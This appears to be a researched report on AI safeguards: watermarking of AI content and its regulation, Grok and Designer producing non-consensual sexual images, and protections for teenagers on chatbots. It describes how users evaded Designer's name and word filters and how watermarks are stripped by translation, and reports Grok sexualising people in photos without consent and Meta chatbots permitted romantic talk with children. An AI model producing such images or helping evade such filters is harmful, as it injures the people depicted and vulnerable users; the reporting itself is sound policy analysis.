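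In 2024 OpenAI began attaching C2PA credentials, a form of metadata, to images from DALL·E 3, and later to output from its newer image generator and from Sora, its video generator, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance*. It added Google's SynthID watermark to its images in May 2026, three months before the EU and California rules took effect. The metadata can carry more detail, but the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot.

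OpenAI also had a text watermark, which it didn't release. According to Willison (2024), it had had working prototypes for about two years when The Wall Street Journal revealed this in August 2024. In a survey the company commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. But the Journal reported that when OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users that month, nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text and a rival didn't.

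OpenAI confirmed that the watermark existed and explained its hesitation. It could detect the mark after light paraphrasing, but bypassing it was "trivial" for users who translated the text or had another model rewrite it. OpenAI also worried about people who use ChatGPT to improve their writing in English as a second language, according to The Decoder (2024). An update to OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) adds that the company had prioritized audio and images because people widely consider them riskier.

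Users can bypass the watermark, but that doesn't explain much, since OpenAI was already shipping image metadata that a screenshot removes. The worry about non-native speakers is stronger because it applies particularly to text. A student who used ChatGPT to fix grammar could face the same accusation as one who had it write the whole essay.

The user survey also suggests a commercial reason. People don't much mind a hidden watermark in a picture of a dragon, but they often present ChatGPT's text as their own, which a watermark could reveal. Users were answering a question about a rival that didn't watermark, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would do if every chatbot had to. Google took the commercial risk with Gemini, but it also runs the world's largest search engine, so it has a reason to want AI-generated pages to be recognisable.

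### Fifty image generators in 2025

Rijsbosch and colleagues studied 50 popular image generators to find out how common marks were beyond the best-known companies. They chose the systems from Google searches, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, and tested each system with its default settings.

The researchers asked each generator for a picture of "A PhD student" and for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused the second request, they asked for a fake photograph of a flood in Maastricht instead. They then inspected the files' metadata, ran the available watermark detectors, looked for visible labels and read the companies' documentation.

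Nineteen systems (38%) had some machine-readable mark, though five of those marked only some of their images. Twelve of the 19 used metadata and eight used an invisible watermark; Gemini used both. Visible labels were rarer.

| Kind of system | Tested | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company runs its own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| App that uses another company's model through an API | 15 | 6 | 3 |
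| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| App that doesn't disclose whose model it uses | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 19 | 9 |

Nine of the 50 systems (18%) applied visible labels, but the paper's summary gives 8% as the figure for deepfake labels. The lower figure apparently counts only the four systems whose visible labels users couldn't remove. In the other five, users could avoid the label by unticking a box or paying for a subscription. None of the nine had a separate label for deepfakes, so outputs showing the PhD student and Donald Trump were labelled the same way.

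The companies that removed labels for paying customers made the removal of a safeguard a selling point, evidently because they expected people to pay for pictures without a sign of AI. This is consistent with the other result, that eight of the ten companies with their own models added a mark viewers couldn't see, but only two added one they could see.

Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that large companies mark images partly for their own benefit. Google, X and Microsoft run search engines or social networks that could fill up with unlabelled fakes. A developer may also want to recognise AI images so that it can leave them out of future training data. Makers of small apps have neither concern, and they can't rely on the model's developer to mark images for them, because marks in a developer's own app often didn't carry over to other apps built on the same model. Downloaded image models have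 the same problem.

The true number of marked systems may be somewhat higher. A company could have used a watermark it didn't mention, and some apps had no download button, so saving the picture another way may have removed its metadata. Still, companies that used marks had little reason to hide them, and a mark the public can't check for doesn't help much. The EU had passed its law but wasn't yet enforcing these rules, so the study shows what developers did when the deadline was more than a year away.

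### The rules in China, the EU and California

China was the first of the three to require both visible and hidden marks. Its labelling measures, which four government agencies issued in March 2025, took effect that September. The three sets of rules differ in what they cover and who must follow them.

| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 |
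| Hidden mark | Metadata required; watermark encouraged | Required | Required |
| Visible label | Required where people might be misled | Required for deepfakes and some published text | Developer must offer it as an option |
| AI-generated text | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Who checks for marks | Online platforms | Anyone, using a detector from the developer | Anyone, using a free detector from the developer |

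In China, platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and, if they find one, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the platform detects other signs of AI, it must mark the content as suspected AI-generated. A developer may give a user an unlabelled copy on request, but the user must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the developer must keep a record for at least six months. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

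A watermark only helps if somebody looks for it. Under this arrangement, a Chinese user scrolling through videos should see a notice without doing anything. The arrangement also makes it easier for the state to trace what people publish.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of AI systems to mark their output so that machines can recognise it as AI-generated, using methods that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Organisations that use AI professionally must tell viewers when they make a deepfake. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Breaking these rules can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

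A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply with Article 50 of the EU AI Act. For images, video and sound, it calls for signed metadata, an invisible watermark and a free detector. Text in a chat window needs only a watermark, because it can't carry metadata, and text under 200 tokens needs neither. Companies may restrict their text detectors to verified experts for now because text detection is less reliable, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026).

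The 200-token limit came out of discussions with the major developers. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, responded to complaints that watermarks spoil AI writing by saying that quality suffers only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

Eighty-two companies signed the section of the code that commits them to build a detector. Anthropic counts about 190 signatories in total, but the code also has a section for organisations that publish AI content.

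California's AI Transparency Act covers systems with more than a million monthly users. Legislators had planned to start it in January 2026 but moved it to the same day as the EU rules. Unlike the EU, they gave existing systems no extra time after that.

### Text watermarks after August 2026

Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their text with a version of SynthID-Text, and said this was to comply with the AI Act. Anthropic was compelled to adopt the watermark, though it chose to sign the code.

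The watermark applies worldwide. Anthropic says it has no lasting way to limit the mark by region and is still looking at other approaches, so it seems to have applied the European rule elsewhere mainly for technical reasons rather than out of goodwill.

Claude's watermark may also go further than the law requires, since Article 50 exempts standard editing such as correcting grammar. Stan (2026) objects in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Claude's mark flags text the model has only proofread, while a fully AI-written article can appear without a visible label. Anthropic explained the next day that only the words Claude chooses can carry the mark, so a few corrections may be too little to detect. This should protect most people who use Claude as a spellchecker, but not those who ask for heavier editing, because the detector can't distinguish an essay Claude edited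 from one Claude wrote.

OpenAI limited its default text watermark to the places where it had to use one. In October it said it would add the watermark, textGrain, to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in the EU over the following weeks. API customers anywhere can turn it on, but it is off by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents the plan as a response to the AI Act and describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

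This is about as clear a result as the border test can give. OpenAI had a text watermark by 2024 but held it back, then introduced one by default only where the law required it. The doubts it expressed in 2024 were probably sincere, because it repeated some of them in 2026 and limited the detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. But it still shipped a watermark to comply with the law, and without the law it probably wouldn't have shipped one yet.

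### Detectors that miss their own images

A hidden mark is useful to the public only if people can check for it. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and WITNESS, a human rights group, tested whether people could. The two organizations examined 13 companies that appeared to have enough users to fall under California's law, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok, the image generator Midjourney and the voice company ElevenLabs. They left out Anthropic because it doesn't generate photorealistic images or videos.

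Seven of the 13 companies didn't appear to have a dedicated public detector, apparently in breach of the law. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the images from its own generator. This should be the easiest test, since the company controls both the generator and the detector and nobody has had a reason to disguise the images.

The tests came soon after the deadline, so some of the missing detectors may have been late. But California had passed its law in 2024, and the companies knew the requirements well in advance. Indicator also found that some companies publicly committed to watermarking only after the rules took effect.

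Developers can also comply with the hidden-mark rules without telling ordinary viewers anything. Someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark unless the chat app displays it or they find the right detector. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency". Europe's separate rule on visible labels covers professional deepfakes but not fakes that people make for personal use.

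The EU gave developers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Most of the chatbots and image generators people used that summer were in this group, so their developers could leave output unmarked until then without breaking the EU rule. The August tests came before the deadline, so they can't show how many have complied since.

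## Sexual images of real people and children

A safeguard against fake nudes has to stop the image generator from producing them, because a hidden watermark does little for someone whose classmates are passing around a fake nude of them. OpenAI and Adobe launched their generators with safeguards that block such images. Microsoft tightened its own after a scandal in January 2024, and xAI added important ones only in January 2026, after its chatbot Grok had posted millions of sexualised images on the social network X.

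### What an image generator can check

The operator of a hosted image generator can use a classifier to remove explicit pictures from its training data, but this can have side effects. When OpenAI filtered the data for DALL·E 2, the word "woman" became 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" only 6%, because the classifier had removed more pictures of women. OpenAI then reweighted the remaining pictures to compensate.

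The company can also check each prompt against a list of forbidden words and names, or with a language model that reads the whole request. Lists cost little to run, but people get around them by misspelling words or describing a scene without sexual words.

An output classifier works fairly well for nudity but badly for a picture of a woman in a bikini. Such a picture could be an advertisement or a fake of a colleague, and the image alone doesn't show whether the woman consented.

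A generator that lets people upload photographs needs a rule about editing them. It can reject any upload with a realistic face, or accept the photo but refuse to remove clothing from the person in it. Either rule will block some harmless requests, such as one from a user who wants to see how they would look in a new swimsuit. Sexualised pictures of children are simpler to handle because consent is irrelevant, so the company can refuse every request.

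The image generator Stable Diffusion is open-weight, so people who downloaded it could simply delete its output filter.

### Generators that launched with limits

OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to a small group of users in April 2022. By then it had removed the most explicit pictures from the training data, filtered prompts and uploads, and taken steps to prevent realistic images of real people's faces. Users couldn't upload photos with realistic faces until September 2022, when OpenAI lifted the ban, saying that its filters had improved. Fake pornography of celebrities had been circulating online for years, so OpenAI knew about the danger, but it adopted these safeguards without a scandal or law forcing it to.

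Adobe released a test version of its Firefly image generator in March 2023, trained on its own stock photo library, openly licensed work and pictures whose copyright had expired. Adobe's main concern was copyright, because its customers are designers who need pictures they can publish without being sued. But its stock library doesn't accept pornography, so the training data was also fairly clean. A choice Adobe could advertise to customers therefore also gave it some protection against sexual images.

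### Microsoft Designer and the Taylor Swift images

Microsoft Designer, a free design tool, used OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Designer had filters from the start, and they blocked the most obvious requests.

In late January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. One post drew more than 45 million views in the about 17 hours before X removed it. The technology news site 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members recommended Designer to one another. Members got past its name filter by typing "Taylor 'singer' Swift", and past its word filter by describing poses and objects instead of sex.

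Microsoft said it couldn't confirm that the images came from Designer, but it closed these loopholes within days. The speed suggests that the fix was reactive and fairly easy, since Microsoft only had to strengthen its existing filters.

Microsoft may also have had a warning. Shane Jones, one of its engineers, said he reported a way around DALL·E 3's safeguards in December 2023 and that Microsoft told him to take down a public letter about it. OpenAI replied that the technique didn't get past its safety systems. If Jones was right, the case resembles the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, where public embarrassment had more effect than testers' doubts.

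### Grok on X, December 2025 to January 2026

xAI, which owns X, had taken a different approach to sexual content. Since August 2025, its image and video generator had offered a "spicy" mode.

On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature for altering real photographs, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Anyone could also ask Grok's public account on X to change a picture, and it would post the result publicly. On 31 December, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

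Requests then surged. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, The New York Times, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the nine days before. Many users were asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs or pose them sexually.

The surge may have helped X's business. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

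Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, had contacted X the day before. On 8 January (some reports say the 9th), X limited Grok's image creation to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* says X had turned the problem into "a premium feature". Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

On 14 January X said it would no longer let anyone, paying or not, prompt Grok's public account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". It also announced extra blocks in countries where such images are illegal.

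X's restrictions were clearly reactive. X added the paywall three days after Ofcom first contacted it, and the broader limit two days after the investigation began. The country blocks also count as reactive under the border test. Engineering difficulty is a poor explanation for the delay, because OpenAI had limited pictures of real people in DALL·E 2 almost four years earlier.

### Two estimates of the number of images

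The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, each estimated how many of Grok's images were sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the exact counts in the CCDH's sample.

| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
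| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 |
| Method | One AI model looked for women and another for sexual content; people checked a selection | An AI tool helped classify the images |
| People covered | Women | Women, men and children |
| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% (12,995 images) |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |
| Sexualised images of children | No estimate | About 23,000 (101 in the sample) |

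The estimates are compatible because the CCDH counted more kinds of people and the Times chose a cautious figure. A sample of 20,000 is large enough to estimate the overall total, with a margin of sampling error of about 1%. The figure for children is less certain because it comes from only 101 pictures. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and the reviewers also had to judge ages by eye or with software.

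The CCDH's definition of a sexualized image matters more than its calculation of the total. It counted any realistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, and any showing sexual poses or fluids. The total therefore includes pictures of people in transparent tape, but may also include fairly ordinary beach pictures.

Neither estimate shows how many people had their pictures altered without consent. The CCDH didn't look at the prompts or the original photos, so it couldn't tell whether an image showed a real person or whether the original was already sexualised. The Times also classified the finished images, which can't show whether the people in them consented.

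Reuters reviewed ten minutes of public requests to Grok in early January and found 102 attempts to put people in photographs into bikinis, according to the German broadcaster DW. At that rate, there would have been almost 15,000 attempts in a day, but Reuters chose a busy midday period, and not every attempt succeeds. Non-consensual editing was clearly common, though nobody has a reliable total.

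X was also slow to remove what Grok had already posted. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". That doesn't contradict the CCDH's finding, because its definition of sexualised images includes images of children in swimwear.

### How well the fix worked

The 14 January limit covered Grok's public posts. Grok could also make images in private, through a separate tab on X, an app and a website. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites reports that people in the UK, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear the next morning.

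Even the public account applied the new rule narrowly. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that it mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A reporter for The Verge used Grok to undress pictures of himself for free on the app, the website and X's chatbot tab, as described in Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. The website did not require an account.

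The most systematic test came from nine Reuters reporters. They gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They often added that the person hadn't agreed, or was shy, or had survived abuse. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the results:

- From 14 to 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%).
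- On 27 and 28 January, it did so for 29 of 43 (67%).
- ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every one of the same or nearly the same prompts.

The drop from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of improvement. With so few prompts, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if nothing had changed, and Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had altered anything.

In the 24 cases where Grok didn't produce what the reporters wanted, it called the request inappropriate in only seven. In other cases it gave an error message, didn't answer, or drew somebody else. ChatGPT and Llama explained that editing or sharing such images without consent was wrong. xAI seems to have put some blocks around the model without training it to recognise this kind of request, though Reuters's test isn't enough to be sure.

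The reporters didn't ask for full nudity or sex acts, so the test doesn't show whether Grok would have produced those. Reuters published the findings on 3 February in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). xAI responded only with a stock reply, "Legacy Media Lies."

The fix was therefore incomplete, but it did reduce the most visible harm. In early February, Grok's public account was no longer posting these images in such large numbers. It is less clear whether this has lasted, since the careful tests all date from the first weeks. Other companies did not visibly follow X, largely because the best-known chatbots already refused these requests. Apple and Google could have pressed xAI to extend the fix to the Grok app. They had removed similar "nudifying" apps from their stores but kept Grok despite an open letter from 28 women's and other advocacy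 groups.

### What the regulators have done

Ofcom soon called the new limits "a welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. This eased some of the pressure about two weeks after the scandal began, while Reuters was still getting sexualised images from the chatbot.

Ofcom's investigation continued, but on 3 February the regulator decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The UK's Online Safety Act mainly covers services where users share content with one another, which includes X but not every AI chatbot. The private uses of Grok, where X's fix was weakest, were therefore the hardest for Ofcom to regulate.

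Ofcom then announced its own test, in which researchers would use X and Grok during February and March from accounts Ofcom controlled. It has not published a finding on whether Grok continued to produce illegal images, though some news reports of its October update gave the impression that it had. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) mentions continued generation in the middle of its account of Ofcom's work, but it credits Reuters, and the description matches Reuters's January tests.

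The update in Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports a different problem, which under certain conditions let accounts that hadn't proved their age see pornography on X that was meant to be behind an age check. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then dropped the child-protection duties from the investigation for now, without ruling on them, to concentrate on illegal content.

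The case was still open at the start of December, almost 11 months after it began, and Ofcom hadn't issued the provisional notice that must come before a penalty. Ofcom could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But X made its main changes within days of the first contact, so the prospect of an investigation and the bad publicity evidently mattered more than any ruling.

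Ofcom seems to want to act faster. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, its head of online safety suggested a new power for the regulator to order a company to take interim action in urgent cases (Griffiths, 2026). At present Ofcom has to ask a court, and it needs nearly as much evidence for a temporary order as for a full one.

The European Commission opened its own formal investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the Commission will assess whether X properly examined and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features in the EU.

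In the United States, the states acted first. California's attorney general opened an investigation and on 16 January ordered X and Grok to stop generating explicit images of people without their consent. Thirty-five state attorneys general wrote to xAI asking how it would prevent such images. Their questions covered bikinis, underwear and suggestive poses as well as nudity, a broader range than most of the laws cover.

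### New laws on fake intimate images

The US Take It Down Act became law in May 2025, before the Grok scandal, and made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. This duty came too late for the January surge, and it probably wouldn't have applied to many of the pictures anyway, because the Act covers nudity and sexual acts but not swimwear. The Act also doesn't require image generators to have any safeguards.

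British law has mostly dealt with the people who make and share the images. Since February 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to. According to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026), the government also planned to use its Crime and Policing Bill to ban nudification apps, which make people in photographs appear undressed. Ofcom (2026) warned platforms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

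The EU has gone furthest in regulating the systems that generate these images. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material and systems that generate or manipulate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent. Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, more than twice the maximum for breaking the EU's rules on watermarks.

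According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), the ban covers not only products advertised as nudification apps but also systems that produce such images as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" outcome. A method that works for any user might meet that test, though a trick that worked once for one user presumably wouldn't. The Law Society of Ireland described the deal behind the law as a ban on selling systems without reasonable safety measures. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such measures. The law now comes close to requiring general-purpose image generators in the EU to have safeguards that OpenAI once added on its own initiative.

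The Grok scandal probably helped bring about the ban. The European Commission's original November 2025 proposal didn't include one, and the EU's member states and Parliament added it in 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. But the ban's wording may not cover much of what Grok did. A picture of a colleague in an ordinary bikini shows no intimate parts and no sexual activity, so xAI could have a good argument that most of the images in Reuters's test fall outside the ban.

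Enforcement will also vary. Each EU country has to name an authority to oversee the rules, and a week before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

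## Protections for minors and people in distress

Teenagers can also be harmed by their own conversations with a chatbot, especially if they are lonely or thinking about suicide. OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta let teenagers use their chatbots, and each added most of its protections for teenagers after a lawsuit or a press report. Anthropic has never allowed minors to use its own app, which avoids much of the problem but relies on users to be honest about their age.

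### How the protections work

ChatGPT's parental controls start with an invitation, sent by email or text message, to link a parent's account with a teenager's. The parent can then set quiet hours, when the teenager can't use the chatbot, and turn off features such as voice mode, but can't read the conversations. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, though the parent gets a notice, according to the technology site Thurrott.

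Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* that a parent and teen must both opt in to the parental controls, so the controls are not a default. Many families never set them up. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute, argues from experience with social media that parental controls don't help most families. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American group that reviews technology for parents.

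Age prediction can restrict a minor's account without a parent's involvement. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a user is under 18 from how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active, how they use it and what age they gave. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT limits graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. ChatGPT applies the same limits when the estimate is uncertain. An adult can lift them by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company.

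Suppose 150 of every 1,000 users are teenagers and the system misjudges 10% of each group, roughly the error rate that The Next Web reported in March 2026. The system would then put 15 teenagers in the adult version and 85 adults in the restricted version, where adults would make up almost 40% of users. OpenAI could catch more of those teenagers by making the system stricter, but then more adults would have to send a selfie or accept a chatbot meant for children.

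If ChatGPT detects signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent whose account is linked to the teenager's by email, text message and phone alert. The parent learns that there may be a safety risk but not what the teenager wrote. Human review should reduce false alarms, but strangers may read some of a teenager's most private messages.

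No such alert goes out for a teenager without a linked parent, and an adult's family doesn't get one either. For these users, the main protection is the model's training to recognise distress and suggest a helpline. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that this training could become less reliable in long conversations. It has since given its models short summaries of earlier warning signs. In its own tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, the summaries improved the rate of safe responses by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. OpenAI has also announced an option for adults to choose a contact who is notified if the adult may need support.

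Break reminders are much simpler. ChatGPT suggests that teenagers take a break after 90 minutes of activity within three hours, and they can ignore the suggestion.

### OpenAI and the Raine lawsuit

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their claims in *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations were but didn't end them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI already had the means to end the conversations, since it blocked users who asked for copyrighted material.

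By then, ChatGPT had been open to the public for almost three years. The table shows how OpenAI's protections developed around the lawsuit.

| Date | Days from the lawsuit | What was new | What OpenAI already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 22 before | Break reminders for all users | Training to suggest helplines |
| 29 September 2025 | 34 after | Account links, quiet hours, alerts to parents | Training to suggest helplines |
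| 20 January 2026 | 147 after | Age prediction | Content limits for users who said they were under 18; parental controls |
| 18 August 2026 | 357 after | Study Hours, homework reminders, warnings about uploading private images, tighter limits on expressing feelings | Age prediction, content limits, parental controls, break reminders, Study Mode |

ChatGPT for Teens, released in August 2026, was partly a new name for existing protections. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) acknowledges that the release builds on earlier tools. Some coverage made it look newer than it was. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) lists quiet hours among the additions, but parents had been able to set them since September 2025. OpenAI also promised parents new alerts about eating disorders, due some weeks after the launch.

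The bigger change, age prediction, had come in January. Until then, teenagers got the stricter content limits only if they gave their real age or linked their account to a parent's. Age prediction was supposed to extend those limits to teenagers who did neither.

OpenAI says it was already working on the problem. On the day of the lawsuit, it said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it had planned to share more after its next major update but felt it should speak sooner because of recent "heartbreaking cases". A week later, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) promised parental controls within a month and said the wider work had "already been underway".

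Some evidence supports this. When OpenAI announced the break reminders, before the lawsuit, it also said it was developing tools to detect distress. Thirty-four days is a short time to build account links and alerts and organise a team of reviewers, so OpenAI had probably done some of the work already.

But OpenAI announced the parental controls only after the Raines sued, and the pressure grew while it was finishing them. *Testimony of Robbie Torney* (2025) cites a letter of 5 September in which California's attorney general warned OpenAI about harm to children. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, opened an inquiry six days later. On 16 September, the day a Senate committee heard testimony on chatbots and children, OpenAI announced it was creating a version of ChatGPT for under-18s. The parental controls were therefore reactive. The lawsuit probably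 determined when OpenAI released them, even if OpenAI already had the idea.

OpenAI had also known since at least 2023, when Italy's regulator demanded an age check, that it couldn't tell children from adults. Privacy concerns can make a company hesitate, since checking ages requires collecting more information about everyone. Altman addressed this conflict in September 2025, writing that "we prioritise safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens", as The Brew News quotes him. OpenAI wanted to give adults more freedom, and it presented age prediction partly as a way to "treat adults like adults". The feature also had a commercial purpose, because OpenAI's plan for adult content depended on separating adults from minors.

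These measures came too late for the families. Their lawyers doubt that OpenAI will keep its promises without outside checks (So, 2026, *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens*). The children's advocacy group Fairplay (2025) objected that "just labeling something a teen version does not make it safe".

Nobody can know whether the new features would have saved Adam Raine. His parents would have received an alert only if they and Adam had linked their accounts. Automatic limits on conversations about self-harm might have helped more, because they wouldn't have depended on his parents knowing how he was using ChatGPT.

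### Character.AI and the Garcia lawsuit

Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, faced a similar lawsuit ten months before OpenAI did. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship, according to KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*.

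At almost the same time as the lawsuit, Character.AI announced changes including a pop-up directing users to a suicide helpline, a notice after an hour of use and a clearer reminder that the characters weren't real. In December 2024, days after two more families sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers with stricter limits on romantic and sensitive content. The separate model was the main new feature, as the announcement repeated the one-hour notice and the reminder. The following March, the company added a weekly email telling parents how long their child had used the app and which characters they talked to most.

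None of this satisfied the company's critics. In April 2025, Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* concluded that nobody under 18 should use Character.AI or similar apps. On 29 October, Character.AI said it would end open-ended chat for minors by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. Minors could still make stories and videos with the characters.

Ending open-ended chat for minors went well beyond a content filter, because chatting was the main reason to use the app. Character.AI said minors made up only about a tenth of its users, which limited the loss, and by then it faced several lawsuits, the FTC inquiry and a proposed federal ban on AI companions for minors. The chats ended 13 months after Garcia's lawsuit. The company seems to have tried cheaper protections first and given up teenage customers only when those weren't enough to protect it.

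### Meta after the Reuters report

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them, which it could do quickly because it only had to edit a document.

Two weeks later, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to talk to teenagers about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance. It also limited which AI characters they could use, and described both changes as temporary. In October it promised that parents would be able to switch off private chats with AI characters, in addition to the time limits Instagram already offered. In January 2026, before those controls were ready, it decided to suspend teenagers' access to the characters altogether, though they could still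 use Meta's general assistant.

Common Sense Media found that Meta's assistant missed clear signs of self-harm and took part in planning dangerous activities with test accounts. Meta's changes were about as clearly reactive as X's changes to Grok, since Meta's written rules had expressly permitted some of the behaviour it later banned.

### Companies that began with adults only

Anthropic has required users of its Claude app to be at least 18 since it opened the app to the public in 2023. It was not responding to a lawsuit over a child's death when it set this limit. Users confirm their age when they sign up, and Anthropic closes accounts that it finds belong to minors.

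Anthropic's age limit was easier for the company to adopt than it would have been for OpenAI or Meta, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. The limit is also easy to get around, since a 15-year-old can tick the box confirming their age and get the adult version of Claude with no parent linked to the account. It may therefore do more to protect Anthropic from blame than to protect children.

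Google opened Bard only to adults in March 2023 and let teenagers in that November, with extra content limits already in place for them. It therefore shipped at least some protections for teenagers before any lawsuit over a child's death linked to a chatbot.

### Where the lawsuits stand

No court has decided whether ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. OpenAI denies that it did, and has argued that Adam broke its terms of use, which required a parent's permission. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that on 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', to be coordinated. Some of the lawsuits concern adults, whom a teenage mode wouldn't have protected. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that in December the families were still waiting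 to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

Florida then sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states did so on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, but also of collecting children's data without proper consent. Advertising a protection that doesn't work can therefore create its own legal risk.

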